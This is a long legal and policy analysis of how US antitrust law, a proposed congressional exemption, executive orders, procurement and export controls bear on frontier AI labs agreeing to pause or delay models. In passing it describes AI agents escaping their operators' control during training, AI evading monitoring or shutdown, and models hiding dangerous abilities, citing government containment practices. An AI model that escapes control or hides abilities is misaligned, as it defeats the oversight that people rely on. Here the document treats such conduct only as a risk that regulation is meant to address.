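The Justice Department's antitrust division can act fast in an emergency. In March 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, it promised to answer requests about public health within seven days. In April it cleared a plan by medical distributors to work with each other and the government to get masks and gowns to hospitals. That July it allowed a group of drug companies to share information about factories that could make antibody treatments. Those plans helped more products reach patients. A pacing agreement would keep products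 from customers, so the division would find it much harder to clear than a joint testing team whose members could still release their models when they liked.

A favourable letter also could not clear the work OpenAI says it has already done with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because the division reviews only proposed conduct. The letter states the division's intention on the day it signs, and the division keeps the right to sue later. The division says it has never brought criminal charges against a company that fully disclosed its plan beforehand. That is reassuring for executives, but it does not rule out civil lawsuits.

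The FTC's promise is slightly firmer. If the commissioners approve a plan and later change their minds, they will not take action against a company for what it did in good faith, as long as it disclosed all the relevant facts and stops promptly when told to. An opinion from FTC staff does not bind the commissioners in this way.

Labs would also have to consider who will run these agencies in a few years. Woodward is at least the third person to lead the Antitrust Division in two years. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act, so those appointed by the next president could still charge labs over a pause they agreed to in early 2027.

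Neither kind of letter stops a private plaintiff or a state attorney general from suing. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* could have filed the same complaint even if the labs had received a favourable letter. The labs could show the letter to the judge, who might find it persuasive but would not have to follow it. Asking for a letter is also risky, because the division normally publishes both the request and its answer. If the division refused to clear the plan, private plaintiffs would have a detailed description of it.

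### Joint research and standards bodies

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act binds private plaintiffs and states because it is a statute. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when it feared that antitrust law was discouraging American companies from doing research together while Japanese companies did so freely. Congress extended the Act to joint production in 1993.

The Act requires courts to judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, which rules out per se condemnation, but it does not make joint research immune from antitrust law. If the members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, plus legal fees. In the earlier example, where subscribers lost $240 million, the award would fall from $720 million to $240 million. A member can recover its legal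 fees if the plaintiff's claim was frivolous or in bad faith. These rules also apply under state antitrust law.

Suppose Labs A and B set up a team to study how models hide dangerous abilities and to build better tests for them. The team would probably qualify under the Act, which covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. The labs could start without anyone's approval and keep the results confidential within their group.

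The Act gives much less help to labs that agree to pause. Congress excluded from its protection agreements that restrict how a member markets or distributes its own products, with some exceptions for products of the joint venture. It also excluded agreements that restrict a member's other research, unless the restriction is reasonably needed to stop members misusing each other's confidential information. A promise not to release a model would usually fall under the marketing exclusion, and a promise not to train one under the research exclusion. Holland & Knight describe the Act as offering "only partial protection" for pacing agreements, and an agreement that consists only of a pause may get even less.

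Congress amended the Act in 2004 to cover bodies that develop technical standards through an open process that balances different interests, seeks consensus and allows appeals. These bodies get the same protection: courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason and, after notification, they are liable only for actual damages. Congress expressly excluded the companies that take part. If labs used such a body to write a safety test that kept a competitor out of the market, the Act could protect the body but not the labs that voted for the test.

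### Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closest to what Amodei asked for. It already lets the president bring competitors together to make an agreement and gives them a defence against antitrust claims.

The president must first find that conditions exist which "may pose a direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs". He can then consult companies himself or delegate the job to a Senate-confirmed official, who needs the Attorney General's approval before starting talks. The government announces the meetings in the Federal Register, a federal official chairs them and the sponsoring agency keeps a transcript. Meetings are open to the public unless the subject matter, such as classified information, justifies closing them.

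Once the companies have drafted an agreement, the official in charge must certify that it is necessary for national defence. The Attorney General must then consult the FTC's chairman and find that the companies could not reasonably achieve the same purpose with an agreement less harmful to competition, or with no agreement. The agreement can run for five years before it needs renewal.

A company that follows an approved agreement has a defence in civil and criminal cases under federal and state antitrust law. The defence also covers the talks that produce the agreement, if the companies follow the rules. This would meet Amodei's request for protection for "safety conversations". Anyone could still sue, though, and a lab would have to prove that it had kept to the terms. For conduct under the finished agreement, the lab would also need to show that the government had authorised and actively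 supervised that conduct. Even then, a plaintiff could defeat the defence by showing that the lab had acted in order to violate antitrust law.

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act appears to be in force today. Congress set most of the Act to expire on 30 September 2025 unless renewed, but exempted section 708.

Governments have used section 708 mainly to increase supplies or deliver them faster. In 1951, after Iran nationalised its oil industry, American oil companies used a voluntary agreement to reroute supplies to friendly countries. Shipping companies have a standing agreement to provide the military with vessels in an emergency. In August 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency set up an agreement on making and distributing medical supplies during the pandemic. In 2025 the Energy Department began using the section to bring nuclear companies together on securing fuel.

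The statute does not clearly rule out using the section for a pacing agreement, which would hold a product back. Its definition of national defence includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could reasonably argue that AI agents able to break into computer networks threaten both. The argument would be stronger if the agreement covered only models that had failed a safety test for hacking ability. A general promise to slow AI research would be harder to connect to a particular threat.

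The Attorney General's finding could be a bigger obstacle, because he or she would have to explain why the labs could not deal with the danger by pausing separately or sharing test results. Woodward has suggested that existing antitrust law leaves enough room for safety work, which makes it awkward for the department to declare a special agreement necessary. Trump has also dismissed calls for strict AI regulation, as Common Dreams reported, so he seems unlikely to find that American labs are moving dangerously fast. A later president could make that finding without going to Congress, but could not use section 708 to force an unwilling lab to join.

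### Supervision by a state

A state can also protect companies from federal antitrust law. The doctrine comes from *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme that limited how many raisins growers could sell, to keep prices up. The Supreme Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state acting as a government. The case is a useful precedent for a pause because the programme restricted output and most of the raisins went to buyers outside California.

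A state cannot shield a private cartel from antitrust law just by authorizing it. *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) set a two-part test. The state must clearly express a policy of allowing the restriction on competition, and it must actively supervise what the companies do. California failed the second part because it required wine sellers to follow prices that producers had set but never reviewed whether those prices were reasonable. The Court considered this essentially private price-fixing, despite the state's involvement.

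Active supervision means that a state official examines the substance of a decision, has the power to reject or change it, and uses that power. In *FTC v. Ticor Title* (1992), the Supreme Court refused immunity to title insurers whose rates took effect unless state officials objected, because the officials had done little to check the rates.

The supervisor must also be independent of the industry. North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Court held that the board needed state supervision and lacked it. A state AI safety board full of lab employees would face the same problem.

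California could authorise a pause by passing a law that lets labs agree to hold back a model after a failed test. A state agency would then have to review each agreement, decide whether the pause was justified, and either set its terms or end it. The agency would need its own experts who understood frontier models well enough to overrule the companies that built them. Current state laws on frontier models do not authorise pacing agreements.

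A well-run programme would protect the labs from federal antitrust claims, whoever brought them, but another state's attorney general could still sue under that state's antitrust law. Congress could also override the programme with a federal law.

### Asking for a law

Competing labs can already ask the government for a law together without seeking approval, even if they hope the law will hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads ran a publicity campaign for laws that would burden trucking companies. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore together draft a bill that would force every lab to pause, and lobby Congress to pass it.

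Labs cannot start the pause themselves to pressure Congress. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington, DC, agreed to stop taking new cases until the city raised their pay, which it did. The Supreme Court held that their boycott was illegal per se, because it restrained trade before any law changed. Labs that agreed to stop releasing models until Congress regulated AI would risk the same ruling.

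In *Buist*, the plaintiffs treat the waiver request as a sign that the labs were coordinating. Because lobbying is protected, a court could not hold the labs liable merely for asking. But in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965), the Supreme Court noted that a judge may admit evidence of lobbying if it helps to show the purpose of other conduct. A judge could therefore let a jury consider the labs' public request as evidence of a separate agreement to slow down.

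### The protections compared

| Protection | Who grants it | What it covers | Effect on private plaintiffs and states | Problem for a pacing agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General guidelines | Justice Department and FTC | Common types of collaboration | Not binding; may persuade a court | The agencies withdrew the old ones in 2024 and do not appear to have replaced them |
| 2014 cybersecurity statement | Justice Department and FTC | Technical information about threats | Not binding; may persuade a court | Does not cover training limits or release dates |
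| Business review letter | Antitrust Division | One proposed plan | Not binding; may persuade a court | The division can change its mind |
| FTC advisory opinion | FTC commissioners or staff | One proposed plan | Not binding; may persuade a court | The FTC can withdraw it |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Congress; members notify the agencies to limit damages | Joint research, testing and production; standards bodies | Rule of reason; actual damages after notification | Excludes most limits on members' own research and products |
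| Section 708 | President, with the Attorney General's approval | Official talks and an approved agreement | A defence under federal and state antitrust law | Needs a finding of a threat to national defence and active federal supervision |
| State supervision | A state legislature and its officials | Conduct that the state authorises and actively reviews | Blocks federal antitrust claims; other states' laws still apply | Current state frontier-model laws do not authorise it |
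| Petitioning | The courts | Joint requests for government action | Bars liability for the request itself | Does not cover a pause that labs start themselves |

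## What an exemption passed by Congress would permit

On 23 July 2026, seven weeks before Amodei asked for a waiver, members of Congress introduced a bill that would grant one, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*. Senators Adam Schiff (Democrat) and Jim Banks (Republican) introduced it in the Senate, and Representatives Bob Latta (Republican) and George Whitesides (Democrat) introduced it in the House. The lead sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act also support it, according to a press release from Senator Schiff's office, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026).

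The sponsors promoted the bill mainly as a defence against Chinese companies that copy American models, but it would also let labs agree to hold models back, which is the part that matters most for a pacing agreement. The announcement from Senator Banks's office, *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026), does not mention delaying a model.

### The risks it covers

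The exemption applies only when companies are dealing with a "covered artificial intelligence security risk". The bill lists six:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens US national security.
- AI gives substantial help to someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security or public health.
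- AI becomes much harder for the people responsible for it to monitor, control or switch off.
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the dangers above.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to AI, either creating a substantial risk of those dangers or acting for one of the four countries.

The exemption would not cover labs that slowed down out of fear of job losses or copyright claims. But Amodei's two reasons for pacing fit the list of risks fairly well. The first, the attack on Hugging Face, involved both hacking and a loss of control. The second, his worry about AI that builds its own successors, resembles the fifth risk.

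### What labs could do together

Section 3 of the bill contains two permissions. The first lets companies exchange information or assistance about a covered risk, as long as they act in good faith and only to study or reduce that risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so Lab A could lend Lab B the engineers who fixed a jailbreak. A company that receives such help must use it for security and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses.

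Under the second, companies may "coordinate or enter into agreements" to delay or limit the release, use, development, training or testing of AI. Their exclusive purpose must again be to reduce a covered risk. Before the delay begins, they must send the head of the Antitrust Division written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

The bill sets no waiting period or maximum length for a pause, and it does not require any official to approve or supervise one. Labs could therefore stop training on the same day they send their notice. The bill would be much quicker to use than section 708 of the Defense Production Act, but it would also require much more trust in the labs.

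The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to allow other purposes as long as they make up no more than "an insubstantial part" of the action, and courts would have to decide how much that is. Almost any lab gains something when a rival stops work, so the outcome of a lawsuit would depend on why the labs agreed to the pause, not on whether they benefited from it.

### What a lab would have to prove

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so a lab that is sued would have to raise it and prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the bill requires. Customers could still sue and demand the lab's internal emails, and a judge might be unable to determine the lab's purpose without a trial. The bill would therefore do more to reduce a careful lab's risk of losing than to reduce the cost of fighting the case.

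The defence would cover more than Sherman Act claims. The bill borrows its definition of antitrust laws from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which includes state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law. The bill adds that state laws count as consistent to the extent that they do not conflict. A state attorney general might still argue that a stricter state law falls outside that definition, but labs would be much better placed to respond than they are with a business review letter.

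The Attorney General could also seek an injunction against an agreement that violates antitrust law. Even labs that had proved their good faith would lose their protection against that injunction if the Attorney General showed that their conduct was reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall. An administration that disliked a slowdown could argue that a pause would increase these risks by letting Chinese labs catch up, since dangerous Chinese AI is itself a covered risk. If the court agreed, the labs would have to end the pause, but they would keep their defence against claims for damages.

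### What stays illegal

A one-page summary from Senator Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, lists price-fixing, market allocation, boycotts and monopolization as conduct that "stays illegal". In the bill, that list limits only the first permission, on exchanging information and assistance, and not the second, on delays.

The drafters may have left delays out because a joint pause can look like a boycott or a division of the market, so a list that included them could have cancelled the permission. But the omission creates a gap, because the second permission covers limits on "artificial intelligence" in general, not only on the signatories' own models. Suppose three labs and a cloud company consider a fourth developer's model unsafe and agree not to sell that developer computing power. The bill might protect this boycott if they could prove that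 safety was their exclusive purpose.

Ordinary price-fixing is less of a worry. Few judges would believe that the labs had agreed to raise prices for safety alone, even though higher prices would in a sense limit the use of AI.

### A 60-day delay

Lab A's new model has written working code for breaking into a computer network, and Labs B and C expect their next models to do the same. The three labs agree in writing to hold back these models for 60 days while they build safeguards. A written agreement like this carries more legal risk under current law than any other kind of pause.

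The labs would probably be safe under the bill. The danger fits the category of cyber weapons. Their notice to the Antitrust Division would describe the failed test, name the three models and state the 60-day limit. If subscribers sued, the labs would produce the notice, the test results and records of their safety work during the delay.

Suppose the subscribers find a memo showing that Lab B's managers decided to join because the delay would give them time to catch up with Lab A. Lab B would have trouble showing an exclusive safety purpose. The outcome for Labs A and C is less clear. One clause of the bill concerns the purpose of the agreement, and another concerns the good faith and purpose of each company that claims the defence. A court could read them to mean that one lab's bad motive disqualifies the agreement for every lab.

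A six-month halt to all frontier training would also be harder to defend. The bill allows limits on training, but "AI is moving too fast" is not a specific risk. The labs might instead point to evidence that their systems were helping to design more dangerous successors, and explain why every training run had to stop.

The bill would also make a protected promise easier to enforce, because a lab that broke it could no longer argue, as in *Kaiser Steel*, that the promise was illegal. But the bill would do little for the labs in *Buist*, because it has no clause covering past conduct and protects a delay only if the notice came first.

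### Latta's earlier version

In June, Latta had offered similar language to the House as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). His amendment also mentions delays, but its protection is narrower. It would let companies "provide or exchange information or assistance" solely to coordinate strategies for reducing risk through a delay, and it does not mention agreements.

In the example, Latta's amendment would let Labs A, B and C meet and discuss a 60-day delay, if they had first notified the Attorney General and the FTC. It might not protect the delay itself. The labs could reasonably argue that Congress would hardly ask for notice of a "proposed coordinated delay" if it meant to leave the delay illegal. But the Supreme Court held in *Group Life & Health Insurance v. Royal Drug* (1979) that courts should read antitrust exemptions narrowly, so a cautious lawyer would not rely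 on the amendment to protect the delay. Latta's version is closer to the waiver for "safety conversations" that Amodei requested, while the July bill is closer to what labs would need for a pause.

Latta's amendment would also have let the Attorney General or the FTC, which Ferguson chairs, end the exemption for labs it determined were acting in bad faith or "otherwise unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". The second condition resembles the test courts already apply under the rule of reason, so the exemption might have failed in the cases where labs needed it most. The July bill dropped both this power and the FTC's role.

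### The 2015 cybersecurity act as a precedent

The July bill's first permission closely follows the protection that the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies that share cyber threat information or help each other respond to attacks. The second permission has no equivalent in the 2015 act, which does not let companies agree to withhold products from their customers. Supporters often describe the bill as an extension of that act, which is accurate only for the first permission.

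The older law also has a longer list of conduct that stays illegal. Unlike the July bill's list, it includes exchanging customer lists or "information regarding future competitive planning" with rivals. Labs that want to coordinate a delay have to discuss release dates, which are that kind of planning information.

| | 2015 cybersecurity act | Latta's June amendment | July bill |
|---|---|---|---|
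| Sharing threat information and assistance | Protected for cyber threats | Protected for covered AI risks | Protected for covered AI risks |
| Joint delay of a model | Not protected | Protects discussions; unclear whether it protects the delay | Protected |
| Notice before a delay | None | To the Attorney General and the FTC | To the head of the Antitrust Division |
| List of conduct that stays illegal | Limits the whole act | Limits information sharing for security, not delays | Limits information sharing for security, not delays |
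| Expiry date | 11 December 2026, unless Congress renews it | None | None |

The 2015 act is also temporary, and its latest extension runs until 11 December 2026, as MeriTalk reported in *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. On 1 November, 35 business associations urged Congress to extend it through 2035, as section 1706 of the House's defence bill would do. An expiry date forces Congress to review how companies have used an exemption. The July bill has no expiry date, although its clause on delays is more experimental than anything in the older law.

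### The attempt to use the defence bill

The sponsors first tried to pass the exemption as part of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill. Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century, so members often attach measures to it that might not pass on their own.

Latta's amendment, dated 18 June, was meant for the House version. On 13 July, Schiff and Banks submitted an amendment to the Senate version, S. 4784. Its clause on delays used almost the same words as Latta's, so it too protected exchanges of information without mentioning agreements. According to that day's Congressional Record, the Senate neither adopted nor rejected the amendment but ordered it "to lie on the table", so members could take it up later.

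The next day, the Senate voted 50 to 46 in favour of debating its defence bill, short of the 60 votes needed to begin. The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 to 206. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme in the House bill for reporting AI incidents at the Defense Department, but mentions no antitrust exemption. The free-standing bill followed a day later, with the new wording that covers agreements. Both chambers sent it to their Judiciary Committees, according to PolicySoup's pages on *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026) and *H.R. 9914 (119th)* (2026).

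On 17 September, less than a week after Amodei's essay, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators "had secured" a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. The official record supports the headline's more cautious wording, "sought to add". The full Senate could not have adopted the amendment because it had not begun debating the bill, and MeriTalk reported in November that it still had not.

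"Secured" may mean that negotiators had agreed to put the exemption in a manager's amendment, a package of changes that the lawmakers managing a bill offer together. According to a mid-July news report republished by Senator Banks's office (2026), the Senate's package would include three bills on exports of AI chips and chipmaking equipment. Even a place in such a package would not have made the exemption part of a bill that either chamber had passed.

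In early December, House and Senate leaders were preparing the final text, which had not yet been released. They had agreed to include the three export bills, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, which does not mention the antitrust exemption. If the final text leaves out the exemption and the free-standing bill does not pass by 3 January, the sponsors will have to start again in the new Congress.

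Even if the exemption appears in the final text, its scope will depend on the wording. A clause copied from the July amendment might protect only the labs' discussions, while one copied from the free-standing bill would protect a pause.

### Schnabel and Crane's case for the bill

Tim Schnabel and Crane make the fullest case for the bill in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. They had drafted a proposal on the subject through the Law Reform Institute in 2025, and the institute advised the bill's sponsors.

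AI labs may face a collective-action problem, in which each company does what makes sense for itself and the result is worse for all of them. A lab that spends an extra month testing a model may lose customers to a rival that does not. All the labs might prefer the extra month, but none wants to go first, and their lawyers tell them not to agree on it.

Their main example is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. The one-page summary from Schiff's office describes Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges from Anthropic's models. If Anthropic bans an account, its owner can try OpenAI next. The labs could block these users faster if they shared account details and patterns of behaviour.

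Schnabel and Crane cite testimony by Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meserole said distillation had helped cut the lead of US models over foreign ones from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. He also said antitrust concerns had made the Forum's members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and had kept them from discussing how to counter it.

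The first permission would cover sharing account details, which would not require a pause. Schnabel and Crane need a further argument for the second permission. They suggest that labs might first release a powerful model only to trusted partners, to give Chinese labs less opportunity to distil it. If Lab A does this but Lab B sells a similar model to everyone, Chinese labs can distil Lab B's model instead, so the restriction works only if both labs adopt it.

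Their other example concerns government testing. An executive order asks labs to give the government voluntary access to new models for 30 days before release. A lab that offered 90 days on its own would fall behind its rivals, but none would fall behind if all the labs agreed to do so. The agreement would delay every model by two months, and a court might treat it as an output restriction.

This is a good argument that some useful agreements need protection, but it is less convincing as evidence that antitrust law is the main obstacle to them. Much of the evidence comes from the labs, their employees and their industry group, and a company that does not want to help a rival can use antitrust risk as an excuse. Schnabel and Crane acknowledge that competition and personal rivalries also play a part. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI's Lehane said he saw no need for a waiver for his company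 to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

The sponsors' list of supporters is also poor evidence of support for a pause. It includes Google and the Future of Life Institute, but not Anthropic or OpenAI. Gail Slater, who ran the Antitrust Division earlier in Trump's second term, called the exemption "well crafted" in a statement released by Banks's office, but she was discussing information sharing and defences against foreign adversaries and did not mention delays.

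### How well the bill answers its critics

Some critics fear that labs would use safety talks to run a cartel. The American Conservative and the newsletter aicentral have both used the word "cartel" about coordinated safety limits. The bill deals with this risk fairly well. Labs would have to connect any delay to a serious danger, tell the Justice Department about it, and prove their motives if they were sued. A lab that used the talks to discuss prices would not be protected.

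Ferguson's suspicion of companies that want both regulation and an exemption is harder to answer. He said they were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". According to the headline of Koenig's October report, the Trump administration called the companies' request "moat-digging", meaning building defences against new competitors. The bill creates no licences or safety rules, so by itself it would not raise a new company's costs. But Congress might pass it together with such rules, and several of its sponsors also want to regulate frontier models.

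Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, complained on behalf of companies outside the leading group, writing that the rules for AI cannot come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". PYMNTS, citing The Hill, reported that some lawmakers also worry that a waiver would strengthen the largest companies.

Schnabel and Crane point out that smaller developers could use the exemption too. They could share threat information without paying for a long legal review, which would help a startup outside the Frontier Model Forum. But Gomez was worried about who writes the rules, and the bill does not require the largest labs to invite smaller ones to their meetings or consider their objections.

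Smaller companies might not even learn about a pause, because the bill shields the labs' notices from freedom-of-information requests and forbids the Justice Department to release them. Secrecy makes sense for details that would help an attacker, such as how to get around a model's safeguards. Congress could still require the labs to publish the names of the companies, the length of the delay and the kinds of model it covers, for which secrecy makes less sense. It could also limit the exemption to delays of the companies' own models. Those two changes would address much of Gomez's complaint while still letting labs agree to a pause.

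## What the president and federal agencies can require without a new law

An antitrust exemption would let labs agree to slow down but would not require them to. A president would need legal authority to force a lab to stop, and an executive order does not create that authority.

The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman expected a strike to shut the country's steel mills, so he ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize them. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6 to 3, and he had to return the mills despite the war and a plausible emergency. No statute authorised the seizure, and Congress had considered giving presidents such a power in 1947 and decided against it.

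Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in that case. Jackson thought a president's power was strongest when Congress had authorised the action and weakest when Congress had forbidden it. When Congress had done neither, it depended on the circumstances. An order requiring every lab to wait 90 days before releasing a model would at best fall into this last category, and a lab that sued would have a good chance of winning.

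Without a new law, presidents look for an existing statute they can use. Several statutes give the government substantial power over frontier labs, though Congress wrote none of them to make AI safe.

### The order of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June on testing frontier models does not try to bind the labs. Its opening names no particular statute, and it gives instructions only to officials. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave them 60 days to set up a system that works roughly like this:

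1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is working on counts as a "covered frontier model". Nothing obliges it to ask.
2. The government measures the model's hacking abilities with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA design the process with other agencies, and the NSA's director decides what is covered.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
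4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get the model early, partly so that they can strengthen the computer security of critical infrastructure.

The order doesn't require labs to submit their models, and it sets no penalty for a bad result. If Lab A submitted the model that failed its hacking test, the NSA would probably designate it as covered, and officials could study it for 30 days. Lab A could then release it to its partners, even if the officials were alarmed by what they found.

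The benchmark measures what a model can do, so a high score does not mean that the model's safeguards are weak. The text also does not specify what the government should do with its 30 days, so Just Security relied on press reports, which suggested that officials would use the time to find and fix vulnerabilities before the public got the model.

A May draft would have given the government up to 90 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. The final version also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials whom the three lead agencies must consult.

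Section 3(c) reassured the industry by providing that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for new models. That wording stops officials from using section 3 to justify a licence but not from using another law, and section 5 expressly preserves agencies' existing powers. So when Commerce imposed a licence requirement on Anthropic ten days later, it went against the spirit of the order but probably not its text. Anthropic could not have sued over a breach anyway, because section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court.

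Officials presented the finished framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among those present and that the companies agreed to the framework. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download and run.

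The White House had shown companies a draft and taken their comments, but at the August meeting it did not let them copy or photograph the final version. Axios reported in September that the companies were essentially working from memory. It also found that the framework has no process for publicly reporting incidents that happen before a model's release, such as the attack on Hugging Face. A smaller lab that was not at the meeting cannot tell whether the framework covers its next model. Conner also asks whether a lab that takes part may still share its model with a friendly foreign government.

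### What CAISI can ask for

The Commerce Department created CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in 2023 and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. CAISI relies on the authority Congress gave NIST to work on voluntary AI standards.

CAISI gets access to models through agreements with their developers. OpenAI and Anthropic have let it test their models before and after release since 2024. On 5 May 2026 the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined them, and that it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the administration's AI plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of unreleased models, according to Rozenshtein. The department also named CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing.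 Less than a month later, the June order gave the most important decision to the NSA.

CAISI cannot make a lab hand over a model or the records of a training run, and it cannot fine a lab that hides an incident. If a lab ended its agreement with CAISI, CAISI could do little except tell other officials. Its small budget also limits how much it can test, even when labs cooperate.

Federal agencies can still give labs useful advice without a new law. On 16 October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for dealing with AI agents that escape their operators' control during training or testing. The agencies recommend that labs assume agents will find any gap in their security, build ways to shut agents down quickly, and confirm that an agent is contained before letting it resume work. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that an event counts as an incident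 only if an agent did something nobody instructed it to do, which excludes cases where a hacker tricks an agent with planted commands. The agencies also want labs to notify the government about incidents, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, but a lab can ignore all ten practices without breaking any rule.

### Buying models, or refusing to

The government has more power as a customer. It can put safety conditions in its contracts and refuse to buy from a lab that rejects them. The consultancy EY concluded that a mandatory review before release would probably need a law, but it made an exception for procurement policy.

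Congress has already told the Pentagon to use some of this power. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to write security standards for AI systems and apply them to the contractors that develop or host those systems. The Pentagon must also create a standard method for assessing the models it uses by June 2027, and assess its major systems by January 2028. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that labs release new frontier models many times a year. They add that a "major" system must have at least 500 users in the department, so the requirement could miss a very powerful model that only a few officers use.

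The larger difficulty is that the Pentagon seems to want speed more than safety. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in January that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". On 5 June Trump gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to change their buying rules so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several vendors. A different administration could use the same contracts to demand slower and more careful testing.

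Contract terms affect only labs that want the government's business. A lab could refuse them and keep selling to everyone else, so procurement is a poor way to stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a contract with the Pentagon in 2025 worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon later asked to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, partly because it considered current models too unreliable to choose targets without a human. The Pentagon replied that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions the military may carry out.

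Both positions are reasonable for a buyer and a seller, and the government could have just ended the contract. Instead, on 27 February, Trump announced the government-wide ban and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work the next day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to its rival.

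The Pentagon based the label on two statutes, one covering the military's national security systems and a 2018 one covering federal purchases of information technology more broadly. Congress wrote both mainly to deal with suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage or spy on government computers. Officials can use them to exclude a company from certain contracts and to keep its products out of what other contractors supply the government. Hegseth at first declared that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, but neither statute gives him control over a contractor's private purchases.

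Anthropic sued in two courts in March, because challenges under the two statutes go to different courts. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked Trump's order and the label under the military statute. She thought Anthropic would probably show that the government had punished it for publicly criticising the Pentagon's position, which would violate the First Amendment. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the label under the 2018 statute while it considered the case. The judges gave more weight to the military's control over its own technology during a conflict than to the company's financial losses.

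Neither ruling finally decided whether the label is legal, and the administration was still defending it in court in August, according to the Center for American Progress. By then the government's position was rather odd, because the Commerce Department's letter of 26 June had let federal agencies use Mythos again while the Pentagon continued to defend calling its maker a security risk.

The case so far gives other labs only limited protection. Judge Lin's reasoning would protect a lab that argues with the government in public, but it would not require the government to keep buying from that lab. Even a lab that wins may wait weeks for a court order while its customers wonder whether they are allowed to use its products.

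### Export controls

The Commerce Department can apply export controls to a lab even if it sells nothing to the government. The 12 June letter to Anthropic showed how much they can damage a lab's business in a day.

Commerce usually controls exports by publishing a rule, but it can also notify a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in June. The letter cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation against exports that might end up with the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

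Export law also applies within the United States. Giving controlled technology to a foreign national in California can count as an export to that person's country, which is how the letter could cover Anthropic's own employees.

Mayer Brown found several weaknesses in the government's reasoning. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. (The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run it.) In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or source code, and those opinions were still on its website in June. A bill pending in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce power over remote access, which would hardly be needed if the department already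 had it. Finally, the rule concerns military intelligence in a few countries, which makes it a strange basis for cutting off all foreigners.

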